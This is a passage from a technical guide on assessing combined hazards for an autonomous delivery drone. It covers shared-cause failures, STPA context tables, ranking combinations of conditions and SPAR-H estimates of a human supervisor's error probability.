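A separate row for jamming also lets the assessor consider where it happens. If all of it occurs on routes that account for 2% of encounters, the aircraft meets jamming in 5% of encounters on those routes and loses both systems in about 5%. On every other route, it loses both in less than one encounter in 10,000. The overall average of 108 in 100,000 would understate the risk on the routes with jamming and overstate it on the rest. The CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, points drone operators to guidance that calls for a site survey of hazards from high-intensity radio transmissions. The guidance concerns the command link, but an operator could use the same survey to record which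 transmitters also threaten satellite navigation.

A reviewer can find this error by looking for places where the assessor multiplied the likelihoods of two rows, and then asking which single event could cause both. A storm, a faulty software update, a mistake by a shared maintenance contractor, or the failure of a shared power supply or antenna could disable both systems. The probability of losing both cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate probabilities, which is 0.005 in the last example, so the assessor can use that limit when there are no data on shared causes. If the risk is acceptable even at that limit, the assessor does not need to know β.

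### Crediting a safeguard that another condition removes

In the register, the rows for a lost link and for stale information each rely on a safeguard that the other condition removes. With both conditions present the aircraft always fails, as in the earlier two-safeguard calculation, but an assessor who adds up the rows never uses that figure. With the probabilities from that calculation, the expected failures per 100,000 encounters are:

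| | Conditions independent | Shared cause, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Register total, with each safeguard always credited | 208 | 208 |
| True total, with safeguards lost as conditions combine | 217 | 304 |

The register misses almost a third of the failures when the two conditions share a cause, such as the failure of a radio mast that carries both commands and traffic updates.

If both safeguards become ten times as reliable, the register total falls from 208 to 12, but the true total, which includes the shared cause, falls only from 304 to 119. The register then understates the risk by a factor of about ten, even though every figure in it is correct and has improved.

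A test flight over Salisbury Plain on 11 December 2025 shows how a safeguard can depend on another system. The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, reports that the operator lost command and control of a fixed-wing drone, and that a fault in the drone's navigation module caused it to leave its geofenced area. A geofence is a virtual boundary that an aircraft must stay inside, which requires accurate information about the aircraft's position. A register that counts a geofence as protection against a lost link is therefore correct only while the navigation works. The flight ended in a deliberate descent over an area confirmed as safe. The operator has since added logic that switches to other navigation sources, and a clearer alert for the remote pilot.

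A last-resort safeguard needs the same scrutiny. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes a demonstration flight in which the remote pilot lost control of a 95 kg drone and operated its kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where flights wait to land at Gatwick Airport. When its battery ran out, it fell to the ground about 40 metres from occupied houses. Evidence that a kill switch works while a drone is under normal control would not be enough to count it as a safeguard against loss of control.

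Gorman and Payne give a more general reason why separate scores mislead. Fault tree analysis treats probability and severity as separable, but an autonomous system detects faults and responds to them, so the outcome of a fault depends on what the system can still do. They say both probability and severity need assessing under all applicable conditions, weighted by how likely those conditions are. Their list of operating conditions for an autonomous ship has a single entry for "loss of communication or GPS". An assessor who copied that entry into a register as one row could easily score the loss of either and forget the loss of both.

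A reviewer can check for this error by listing what each safeguard needs and comparing that list with the other rows. Obvious signs of the error are two rows that each rely on what is missing in the other, as the first two do here, and a single safeguard, such as a remote assistant, that appears in many rows as though it were always free to help.

### Assuming a healthy start

Assessors often assume that a system was working normally until a fault occurred. Hulse and Irshad, in *Using Degradation Modeling to Identify Fragile Operational Conditions*, tested this assumption at NASA's Ames Research Center with a simulated rover. They open with the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Severe weather temporarily disabled the probes that measure airspeed while the least experienced of the three pilots was in charge. In their reading, the crew had to deal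 with a degraded sensor while inexperience, workload and stress degraded their own performance.

The simulated rover had to follow a curved line from start to finish. If it strayed more than a metre from the line, it could no longer see it, so it stopped and the mission failed. The simulations covered missions without faults and missions with drive faults, such as a stuck wheel. Further runs repeated both with a worn drive, and with operators at different levels of experience and stress. The simulated operators gained experience over months. Their stress rose during each day, fastest among new operators.

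| Starting state | Missions completed without a fault | Missions completed despite a drive fault |
|---|---|---|
| New drive | Not yet reduced | About 54% |
| Drive after 25 months of wear | About 50% | 2% |
| New operator, first hour of the day | 96% | 51% |
| New operator, ninth hour of the day | 50% | 27% |

A long day roughly halved a new operator's success rate, with or without a fault. Wear also halved the success rate in fault-free missions, but it almost eliminated the rover's ability to survive a fault. That ability began to decline in month 13, four months before the rover started to fail fault-free missions. During those four months, an operator who looked only at the mission record would have seen no problem.

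Hulse and Irshad then combined two levels of operator experience, three of wear and three of stress, giving 18 starting states. They don't give a single figure for the rover's resilience, but describe it as much lower than the separate analyses implied. After 13 months of wear, for example, whether the rover coped acceptably depended on the operator's experience. They conclude that studying one kind of degradation at a time underestimates the hazard when several can be present together.

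The study supports the claim that a combination can be worse than either condition alone, but it does not show that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. In the table, wear raises the failure rate under a fault by 52 percentage points and a long day raises it by 24. Adding both to the starting failure rate of nearly half gives more than 100%, so at the worst levels the combined increase must be smaller than the sum. The size of the effects also depends on wear and stress curves that Hulse and Irshad chose for the demonstration, with a high wear rate and no maintenance. They acknowledge that their degradation models had little influence on one another, and that they did not calculate an overall risk by weighting each state by how often it occurs.

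A reviewer can check the starting state in the assessor's fault simulations. If every run begins with new parts, a charged battery and a rested supervisor, the results apply only to that state. Maintenance records and shift rosters show how often the real system is in it. The system can also start with a fault that nobody has noticed, which records of completed missions will not reveal.

### Testing one condition at a time

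Tests can have the same gap as registers. In one-factor-at-a-time testing, an engineer changes one condition and keeps the others at their nominal levels. For the delivery aircraft, which has four constraints at three levels each, this takes nine tests, one with every constraint at its best level and eight with a single constraint at a worse level. This leaves out 72 of the 81 combinations. Of those, 24 have two constraints below their best level, 32 have three, and 16 have all four.

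Running each of the nine tests a thousand times would give the engineer good estimates of nine failure probabilities but no direct evidence about the other 72. Nobody can calculate an interaction from these results, because they don't include a measurement of p11, the probability of failure under both constraints. Two aircraft with the same failure rates under a lost link alone and a short deadline alone would produce the same test report, even if one failed 1.5% of the time under both constraints and the other 25%.

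Acceptance testing can hide this gap. According to Gorman and Payne, a system must perform reliably at the boundaries of its range of operating conditions to pass. An engineer could test a lost link with minutes to decide, then a full link with seconds to decide, and claim to have covered those boundaries. Neither test covers the corner of the range, where the link is lost and only seconds remain.

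The quickest check is to count the tests in the log that had two or more conditions outside nominal. The reviewer should also check what "nominal" included. A test of lost communications in clear weather, with a fresh battery and an engineer watching, had several favourable conditions that the test plan may not mention.

The engineer can test some combinations by repeating the procedure with the link lost throughout, changing each of the other three constraints in turn. This takes seven tests, six of them new, and covers every pair that includes a lost link. It still misses pairs such as stale information with a short deadline.

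### What separate assessment does well

Assessing one condition at a time requires few tests, and the number grows slowly as conditions are added. With ten conditions at three levels each, changing one at a time takes 21 tests, while running every combination takes 59,049, which is too many to run on a real aircraft.

Assessing one condition at a time finds many faults, including a good share of software faults, which often need only one trigger. When a test fails with one condition changed, the engineer knows where to start looking. If an aircraft fails with a lost link, stale information and a navigation error together, the cause could be any one of them or some combination.

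The loss of the link to a Tekever AR5, a large surveillance drone, shows what an assessor can learn from a single condition. The AAIB (2025) reports that the drone flew in a holding pattern until its crew had set up emergency communications and could fly it back to base. Investigators traced the loss of power on the ground to a backup supply that became isolated when someone disconnected a laptop. The supply's limited endurance and poor cable labels and diagrams also contributed, and the operator has since improved all three. It could have found each weakness by examining the loss of the link alone.

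Many hazards are nearly separate. Gorman and Payne divide an autonomous ship into loosely coupled groups of functions, such as propulsion, hull stability and security, and say that engineers can assess most of the hazards in each group without a model of the whole ship. Logan, Rachunok and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, agree that conventional methods have worked well within clear boundaries. But they object that engineers assessed many systems independently and so missed weaknesses that appear only when systems depend on one another, as hospitals, transport and communications all depend on electricity. The delivery aircraft's fallbacks closely connect the command link, information, time and navigation, so these are among the worst candidates for separate assessment.

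A safety margin can cover some combinations without anyone analysing them. In the register example with a shared cause, the true total was 304 failures per 100,000 encounters and the register gave 208. If the assessor had doubled the failure probability in each row, the register would have given 318, more than the true total. With safeguards ten times as reliable, the same doubling would give 23, against a true total of 119. An assessor who relies on a margin therefore has to show that it is large enough for the combination, and a margin that worked for an older, less reliable aircraft may not work for its successor.

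The assessor can always cover every combination that includes a lost link by making the conservative assumption that every encounter with a lost link ends in failure. The lost-link row by itself then contributes an estimated 1,000 failures per 100,000 encounters, which may rule out an aircraft that is actually safe enough.

### When separate rows overstate the risk

Adding up rows can also count the same failure twice. Suppose that losing the link and losing satellite navigation are each enough to cause a failure, and that the register lists 1,000 failures per 100,000 encounters for each, which add up to 2,000. If jamming takes out both systems in 108 of those encounters, each of the 108 appears in both rows, and the true total is 1,892. If the two losses were independent, the true total would be 1,990, so clustering again lowers the total risk.

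A fallback can also reduce exposure to other hazards. Suppose a delivery flight lasts 30 minutes and the risk of a motor failure is 1 in 100,000 for each minute in the air. The register lists this risk as 30 in 100,000 for every flight. If an aircraft loses its link after 10 minutes and lands at a prepared site 2 minutes later, its risk of a motor failure is 12 in 100,000. An assessor who adds the full motor risk to the risk from the lost link overstates the total for that flight by 18 in 100,000.

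The credit is small, and it disappears if landing at the prepared site goes wrong 18 more times per 100,000 landings than landing at the planned destination. The aircraft also has to find the site, so the assessor can't apply the same credit when jamming has blocked satellite navigation as well as the link.

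## Listing the combinations and ranking them

An assessor who wants to cover combinations needs a list of them to work through. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose the conditions.
2. Give each condition levels, with boundaries where the system's behaviour changes.
3. Mark which conditions cause others or share a cause with them.
4. List every combination of levels.
5. Remove only the combinations that are physically impossible.
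6. Rank the rest.

Marking causes comes before ranking because an assessor who skips it will probably estimate frequencies as if the conditions were independent.

### Choosing conditions with a context table

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for finding unsafe decisions as well as broken parts. The analyst states the losses and hazards to avoid, draws the system as controllers and the processes they control, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could occur. The STPA handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. The definition specifies a context because, as *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) points out, nobody would design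 a system to take an action that was always unsafe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the risk of losing control of AI.

Thomas (2013), in the MIT thesis *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, used a table to search for unsafe actions. The analyst picks one control action, lists the conditions that bear on the hazards, and writes a row for every combination of their values. For each row, the analyst asks whether taking the action would be hazardous and whether not taking it would be. For example, opening a train's doors is hazardous while the train is moving, but leaving them shut is hazardous if the train has stopped and there is a fire on board. Further columns cover acting too early or too late.

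Thomas also applied the method to a nuclear power plant valve that isolates a steam generator. Closing the valve contains a leak, but it also cuts off one way of cooling the reactor. The table has four conditions with two values each: whether a tube in the steam generator has ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe leaks, whether the steam line leaks, and whether other systems can replace the lost cooling. In seven of the 16 rows, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. All seven combine a leak or rupture with inadequate backup cooling. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these rows. Existing controllers could close the valve automatically on any rupture, regardless of backup cooling. Thomas assumed that leaving the valve open may be better in the one row of the seven where a ruptured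 tube is the only leak, because this keeps more cooling available. In the other six, closing it may be better. This was one case study of a generalised plant, and Thomas left it to specialists to confirm which action is less bad in each row.

The rows in these tables describe actual conditions. The next stage considers wrong information as a reason why a controller might choose a hazardous action. In an example from Thomas's (2024) introductory slides, a computer disables a spacecraft's thrusters in mid-air because its internal model wrongly shows the craft on the ground. For the delivery aircraft, it is easier to put the actual conditions and the aircraft's information side by side.

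Suppose the aircraft is descending to a landing site and can either continue the approach or climb away. It continues if its information shows the site as clear. The hazards are landing on an occupied site and running out of energy in the air.

| Row | Site in fact | Site in the aircraft's information | Energy for a second attempt | Continuing hazardous? | Breaking off hazardous? | What the aircraft does |
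|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Clear | Enough | No | No | Continues |
| 2 | Clear | Occupied | Enough | No | No | Breaks off |
| 3 | Occupied | Clear | Enough | Yes | No | Continues: hazard |
| 4 | Occupied | Occupied | Enough | Yes | No | Breaks off |
| 5 | Clear | Clear | Too little | No | Yes | Continues |
| 6 | Clear | Occupied | Too little | No | Yes | Breaks off: hazard |
| 7 | Occupied | Clear | Too little | Yes | Yes | Continues: hazard |
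| 8 | Occupied | Occupied | Too little | Yes | Yes | Breaks off: hazard |

In rows 3 and 6, one action is safe, but wrong information leads the aircraft to choose the other. In rows 7 and 8, neither action is safe, so better information would come too late to help. Engineers have to prevent the situations in those two rows, for example by making the aircraft check before it descends that it has enough energy for a second attempt.

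The link and the time available determine whether anything can correct the mistake in row 3. With a full link, the supervisor may see on camera that the site is occupied and cancel the landing. With enough time, the aircraft may detect the obstruction with its own sensors. If the link is lost and only seconds remain, neither is likely. Adding both constraints to the table, at three levels each, gives 72 rows.

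The table also includes low energy, which is not one of the aircraft's four operating constraints. A full assessment would add it as a fifth, also with three levels, raising the number of combinations from 81 to 243. The example uses only the original four to keep the arithmetic manageable.

Thomas calls the procedure "brute-force" and offers ways to shorten it. If the train is moving, leaving the doors shut is not hazardous regardless of the other three conditions, so one row can replace eight. An analyst can also write a few general rules and use software to fill in the table, flag rows that no rule covers and find rules that conflict. Thomas reports using this approach for tables with hundreds of rows.

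Context tables are good for finding situations in which every part works but the decision is wrong. They don't show how often these situations occur, and they include only conditions that the analyst connected to a hazard. Completeness is still a concern when analysts later work out scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for that stage, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

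### Other sources of conditions and combinations

A taxonomy of the operational design domain is a quick source of conditions outside the vehicle, but it is much weaker on conditions inside the system or its organisation, such as a worn motor, a busy supervisor or a full queue of requests. It also doesn't show which conditions make each other worse. Broader taxonomies fill some of these gaps but produce too many pairs to review. For example, the 565 risk elements that CNA collected would make 159,330 pairs. CNA also sorted them into 13 categories, which make only 78 pairs, so an assessor could start with those and look at individual questions where a pair seems important.

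Incident records contain combinations that few people would invent, such as the silent identification system, missing codes and slow radio relay in the Tornado accident. Larwood and colleagues started from an incident in December 2023, when a busy air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. They imagined an AI system that recommends landing sequences, and found that the controller might not have time to understand its recommendation. An assessor can use old incidents this way to assess a system that has no history of its own. But the records include only combinations that have already occurred and been reported.

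Fault trees are a third source. In a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Thomas (2012) explains how engineers extract minimal cut sets from them. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is sufficient to cause the accident, but would not be if any one of them were removed. A failure that appears in every minimal cut set deserves particular attention. However, a fault tree contains only the events that its author thought of, and usually only failures. One tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that the controller does not notice an alert.

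Because these sources have different gaps, an assessor should use at least two. Comparing the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many conditions are missing from both. Suppose one team lists 20 conditions, a second team working separately lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all conditions, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, so about two are missing. Teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, so the number missing is probably higher.

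### Setting the levels

A level should group values that the system handles in the same way. Thomas notes that an analyst of train doors needs to know only whether the train is moving or stopped, not its exact speed. The levels must also cover every possible value. For example, "open" and "closed" can miss a door that is partly open.

An assessor can miss a failure completely if the levels are too coarse. Suppose the delivery aircraft returns to base after 30 seconds without a message, and the assessor gives the link only two levels, working and lost. Neither level would cover a weak link that delivers one message every 20 seconds. Each message would reset the timer, so the aircraft would never start its return, even though the link would be too slow for the supervisor to answer an urgent question.

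The best places to look for boundaries are the software's timers and thresholds and people's measured response times. If the supervisor typically takes 20 seconds to answer, one boundary should separate decisions that allow 20 seconds from those that do not. Finer levels take more work because they increase the number of combinations. With four levels for each of its constraints, the aircraft would have 256.

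### Marking which conditions come together

The nuclear industry has well-developed methods for listing and ranking combinations of hazards. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, which followed an earthquake and the tsunami it caused, underlined the need to assess combinations of external hazards. *How to investigate and assess combination of hazards* (Berg, 2016) adds that natural hazards rarely happen alone.

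An international project described by OECD (2022) sorts combinations into three types. In a consequential combination, one hazard causes the other. In a correlated one, both have a common cause. In an independent or coincidental one, they happen together by chance. Corrigan (2025), in *Hazard Combinations*, uses a similar scheme for the energy company EDF. Applied to the aircraft's four constraints, it gives the following:

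| Pair | Type | Why they may come together |
|---|---|---|
| Link and information | Consequential | Traffic updates arrive over the link and stop when it fails |
| Link and navigation | Correlated | A jammer blocks both |
| Link and time | Correlated | A storm damages a radio mast and forces sudden turns |
| Information and time | Consequential | With stale traffic information, the aircraft notices another aircraft late |
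| Information and navigation | Consequential | A wrong position matches the aircraft to the wrong part of a correct map |
| Time and navigation | Consequential | Off its route, the aircraft meets obstacles that its plan avoided |

None of the six pairs is clearly coincidental, so multiplying the separate frequencies would be wrong for all of them. The table does not show how large the error would be, but where two conditions share a cause, the assessor can estimate it with a beta-factor model or by giving the cause its own row.

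### Removing only what cannot happen

An assessor may remove a combination if a physical law or the definition of the levels rules it out. For example, glare from the sun cannot occur in complete darkness. A procedure that forbids a combination is not a sufficient reason to remove it. A rule against flying in storms makes storms less frequent in flight, but a storm can still arrive after take-off. An assessor also cannot remove a combination just because its two events never happen at the same moment. *Toward Standardizing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures for Combined External Hazards* (Choi, Itoi and colleagues, 2026) also counts cases in which the effects of one hazard remain when the next one arrives. Lightning could damage an aircraft's antenna in the morning, for instance, and leave it with a weak link in bright sunshine that afternoon.

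There is no physical reason to remove any of the delivery aircraft's 81 combinations, so all of them stay on the list. Although updates come over the link, the aircraft could lose the link and still have complete information, because an update that arrived just before the failure stays correct for a while. The aircraft could also have wrong information and minutes to decide, if it sees one obstacle far ahead and its map omits another.

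A reviewer can ask for the physical reason behind every deleted row. Thomas recommends recording the reasons for rows judged harmless as well, because someone may later reuse the design in a different environment.

Nuclear analysts have too many hazards to assess them all. Choi and colleagues propose a first screening that drops a hazard if it is too rare, too far away, slow enough to prepare for, covered by a worse hazard with similar effects, or unable to shut down the reactor or damage its core. They screen single hazards first but keep some that matter only in combination. For example, a chemical release might not threaten the plant by itself but could hinder the operators and block access to the site while they deal with another hazard. Screening each hazard separately and then combining only those that remain would miss such cases.

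Two of these shortcuts need care when applied to autonomous systems. People can prepare for a slow hazard only if they are free and able to reach the equipment, which a second hazard may prevent. Grouping hazards can also hide differences between them. In their example for Japanese sites, Choi and colleagues sort 25 hazards into 16 groups, which reduces the pairs from 300 to 120. One group, for the external power supply, contains both electromagnetic interference and damage to buried cables. That may be reasonable for a power plant, but only the interference would threaten a drone's radio link.

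### Ranking the 81 combinations

Four things determine where a combination belongs on the list: how often its conditions occur together, how many fallbacks it removes, how severe a failure would be, and how long recovery would take. For the delivery aircraft, assume the following frequencies per encounter:

| Operating constraint | Best level | Middle level | Worst level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command link | 90% | 8% | 2% |
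| Information | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Time to decide | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Navigation | 97% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The aircraft has the six fallbacks described earlier. To count how many a combination removes, the assessor can use these rules:

- A lost link removes asking the supervisor. So does an intermittent link if there are only tens of seconds to decide.
- Stale or wrong information removes deciding alone and landing at a prepared site.
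- A deadline of seconds removes asking, looking again and waiting.
- An undetected navigation error removes returning to base and landing at a prepared site.

Severity is higher when information is wrong or a navigation error goes undetected, because the aircraft can no longer reliably steer away from people. Recovery takes longest when the link is lost, because the supervisor cannot send corrections until the link returns. An intermittent link also slows recovery.

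The list below sorts the combinations by the number of fallbacks removed. Severity breaks ties, then recovery time, then frequency. The frequencies assume independence, as a simple register would. These are eight of the 81 rows:

| Place on list | Link | Information | Time | Navigation | Fallbacks removed | Per 100,000 encounters | Place by frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost | Stale | Seconds | Undetected error | 6 | 0.05 | 77 |
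| 5 | Full | Stale | Seconds | Undetected error | 6 | 2 | 54 |
| **7** | **Lost** | **Wrong** | **Seconds** | **Satellite** | **5** | **1** | **59** |
| 13 | Full | Wrong | Seconds | Satellite | 5 | 44 | 26 |
| 16 | Lost | Stale | Seconds | Satellite | 5 | 9 | 42 |
| 20 | Full | Stale | Seconds | Satellite | 5 | 393 | 13 |
| 53 | Full | Complete | Seconds | Satellite | 3 | 3,929 | 5 |
| 70 | Lost | Complete | Minutes | Satellite | 1 | 1,310 | 9 |

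The combination of a lost link, wrong information and only seconds to decide ranks 7th on the list but 59th by frequency. An assessor who examined only combinations expected in at least 1 in 10,000 encounters would keep 39 and drop 42. The dropped combinations would include this one and 16 of the 21 that remove five or six fallbacks. Together, the 42 would occur in about 92 of every 100,000 encounters.

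Adding a lost link to wrong information and a deadline of seconds moves the combination up from 13th to 7th, because nobody can correct the information until the link returns. It doesn't remove any more fallbacks, because the deadline already leaves no time to ask for help.

The frequency of the triple is also the least reliable figure in its row. Suppose storms bring a lost link and a short deadline together in 1% of encounters, as in the earlier example, and the aircraft has wrong information in a tenth of those because its updates have stopped. The triple would then occur in 97 of every 100,000 encounters, about a hundred times the estimate in the table. The only firm upper limit is the frequency of its rarest condition, wrong information, which occurs in 1,000 of every 100,000 encounters. Ranking by frequency alone would therefore rely on an estimate that could be a thousand times too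 low.

Frequency can still justify dropping a combination under strict assumptions. In the second stage of their screening, Choi and colleagues assume that any hazard that occurs leads directly to core damage, and analysts can exclude combinations with a negligible probability. An assessor of the aircraft could assume that a combination always ends in failure, take the upper limit for its frequency, and drop it if the result is still far below the tolerable failure rate. The assessor could not drop the triple this way unless the operator could tolerate a failure in 1% of encounters. The assessor should also add up the frequencies of the dropped combinations, since many small risks can together exceed the tolerable rate.

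The ranking can put a rare combination first, and its top row would occur only about once in two million encounters if the conditions were independent. However, the first six rows all combine seconds to decide, an undetected navigation error and stale or wrong information, so the assessor can examine them as one scenario that occurs in 2.5 of every 100,000 encounters. The count also treats every fallback as equally useful and assumes that the aircraft knows when to use those that remain, but it may not know this if its information is wrong without any sign. Single constraints rank near the bottom because they remove few fallbacks, so the list only supplements a register. It sets the order of work, but estimating total risk still requires a frequency for every row.

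Other ranking methods need less detail. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written for the Finnish research centre VTT, includes a risk priority number as an optional extension. Such numbers are usually the product of ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, so a low frequency rating can cancel out a high severity rating. Gregorian and Yoo rate how effective the mitigation is instead of estimating frequency. They divide mitigations into design changes, detection followed by a response, and training and procedures. This suits new systems with no failure records, but the assessor has to rate each mitigation under the whole combination of constraints. For example, an alert to the supervisor may be effective when the link is fully working but useless when it is lost.

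### When someone chooses the combination

Past frequencies are a poor guide if an attacker can choose the conditions. Someone with a suitable transmitter might jam the delivery aircraft's command link and send it false traffic reports. They could also wait until the aircraft is close to a building or about to land, when it has only seconds to decide. If a lost link, wrong information and seconds to decide were independent, they would occur together in 1 in 100,000 encounters. If attackers tried to create this combination in 1 in 10,000 encounters and always succeeded, attacks alone would make it ten times as common as that estimate.

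For deliberate attacks, the assessor should mark which conditions an attacker could create and which an attacker could wait for. The assessor should then use the number of attempts as the frequency, and assume that each attempt happens under the worst combination the attacker could create or wait for. This number can rise quickly, because an attacker who finds a combination that works can use it again on every aircraft of the same design.

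## Estimating a supervisor's errors when several conditions are bad

Counting fallbacks treats the supervisor as either available or not. An available supervisor can still give the wrong answer, and is more likely to when time is short and information is incomplete. Many fallbacks rely on a person in that position, such as the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, or Waymo's remote assistants on the evening of the blackout. An assessor therefore needs to estimate how the supervisor's probability of error changes with the conditions.

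Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates the probability of human error. Nuclear engineers developed much of it for control-room staff, and their methods have had to account for several bad conditions at once.

### How SPAR-H works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates human error with a method called SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis). Its current manual, NUREG/CR-6883, dates from 2005. The analyst starts with a base error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains that diagnosis covers all the thinking involved, from interpreting instruments to simply deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button.

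The analyst then rates eight "performance shaping factors", conditions that make an error more or less likely. Each rating has a multiplier. The table gives the adverse multipliers for diagnosis from *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007), with examples for the delivery aircraft's supervisor.

| Factor | Adverse levels and multipliers | Example for the supervisor |
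|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10; inadequate: certain error | An answer takes 25 seconds and 25 remain |
| Stress | High ×2; extreme ×5 | An unexpected alarm |
| Complexity | Moderate ×2; high ×5 | Two aircraft need conflicting routes |
| Experience and training | Low ×10 | A few weeks in the job |
| Procedures | Poor ×5; incomplete ×20; missing ×50 | No instructions for a blocked landing site |
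| Ergonomics, including displays | Poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 | The map and the controls are on separate screens |
| Fitness for duty | Degraded ×5; unfit: certain error | The end of a long night shift |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 | A poor handover between shifts |

Some factors also have favourable levels. Extra time, for instance, divides the error probability for diagnosis by ten.

Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to rate a factor as adverse only if it has a significant effect on the task and they know enough to judge it. If they don't know enough, they choose "insufficient information", which has the same value as a normal rating. This rule needs care with a new autonomous system, because an assessor who knows nothing about the supervisor's display, training or workload would arrive at an error probability of 0.01, the same as for a supervisor working in normal conditions.

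With N as the base probability and M as the product of the multipliers, the error probability is N × M. That can exceed 1, so the 2005 manual adds a correction for cases with three or more adverse factors:

**Error probability = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)**

The correction multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. At a base probability of 0.01, the odds are 1 to 99. If M is 200, the odds become 200 to 99, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.67. The resulting probability stays below 1 however large M becomes.

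### A case with three adverse factors

Suppose the delivery aircraft asks its supervisor whether to climb over an obstacle or go around it. The supervisor needs 25 seconds to work this out and has exactly 25, so the time is barely adequate. The obstacle's height appears on a screen that the supervisor cannot see from the controls, which makes the display poor. An unexpected alarm is sounding, so stress is high.

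| Adverse factors | M | SPAR-H estimate | Sum of separate increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stress | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Time | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Display | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Time and stress | 20 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Time and display | 100 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Time, display and stress | 200 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

With all three factors, SPAR-H gives an error probability of about 0.67, more than three times the 0.20 predicted by adding the separate increases. SPAR-H multiplies their effects by assumption, so it would give a figure above the sum whether or not real supervisors behave that way. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that the three conditions make one another worse.

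The estimate in the table falls from 1.00 to 0.67 when stress is added to the other two factors, which would imply that the alarm makes the supervisor more reliable. This drop is an artefact that occurs because the third factor triggers the correction. An assessor can avoid it by applying the correction to every row, which gives 0.50 for time and display and 0.67 for all three factors.

Unlike the 2005 rule, the 2011 guidance from Whaley and colleagues applies the correction only when the uncorrected result would be greater than 1. Barely adequate time, high stress and moderate complexity have a combined multiplier of 40. For that combination, the 2005 rule gives an error probability of 0.29, while the 2011 guidance leaves it at 0.40. An assessment should therefore state which version it used.

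The supervisor also has to carry out the decision. Whaley and colleagues advise allowing enough time for the action and leaving the rest for diagnosis. If stress is the only condition that affects pressing the right button, the probability of error in that step is 0.002, and the total remains about 0.67. Nearly all of the risk comes from deciding what to do, so improving the button would barely reduce the total.

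### Where the multipliers come from

Boring and Blackman traced most of the multipliers to THERP, a handbook of human error rates published in 1983. The base figure of 0.01 is THERP's median for control-room staff who have 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The figure is 0.1 if they have only 20 minutes, which is the source of the tenfold multiplier for barely adequate time. The doubling for high stress is THERP's value for skilled staff with a heavy task load.

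SPAR-H's multiplier for a poor display comes from THERP, in which the probability of operating the wrong valve is 0.001 when the labels are clear and 0.01 when they are not. SPAR-H applies this tenfold difference to diagnosis as well as action. Using the multiplier for the delivery aircraft would therefore mean estimating a supervisor's difficulty with a map from a figure for badly labelled valves.

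Each of these comparisons changes only one condition. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the underlying data may not multiply in the way the method requires. Where THERP offered no suitable figure, SPAR-H's developers relied on expert judgement. They also departed from THERP in places, such as diagnosis under extreme stress, where THERP gives 0.25 and SPAR-H gives 0.05. Data on extreme stress are scarce, partly because it is hard to study ethically.

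The worked case is also at the edge of the method's normal use. Whaley and colleagues expect staff responding to an accident to have an error probability typically between 0.0001 and 0.1. The combinations of bad conditions that matter most to an assessor can easily raise it above 0.1.

### Whether the effects add or multiply

The NRC commissioned Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to review this question. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) compared existing methods in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* and interviewed eight people who had developed or studied them. Most of the methods multiply the factors' effects together. The interviewees generally said there was no strong mathematical reason for this. Analysts had always done it that way, and it tends to produce higher, more cautious estimates.

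The published experiments suggest that the effects of bad conditions add together. Baweja and colleagues cite two studies that found no interaction between ability and conscientiousness at work, and other research on combined stressors such as heat and noise. The results of that research were somewhat mixed, but very rarely showed a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate ones. However, most of the studies covered only one or two factors, and they were not designed to establish how such factors combine in general. One interviewee suggested experiments that combine three factors at a time.

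The experiments also measure job performance, whereas an assessor may need an error probability, and effects that add on one scale may not add on the other. Suppose a supervisor's answer times are normally distributed, with a mean of 15 seconds and a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and the aircraft needs the answer within 30 seconds. Noise and a poor display each add 5 seconds to the mean.

| Conditions | Average time to answer | Probability of a late answer |
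|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15 seconds | 0.001 |
| Noise only | 20 seconds | 0.023 |
| Poor display only | 20 seconds | 0.023 |
| Both | 25 seconds | 0.159 |

The delays add exactly, but the probability of a late answer under both conditions is more than three times the 0.044 predicted by the sum and less than half the 0.38 predicted by the product. An experimenter measuring seconds would report no interaction, but an assessor counting late answers would find a large one. The laboratory results therefore weaken the case for multiplying, but they do not show that error probabilities add.

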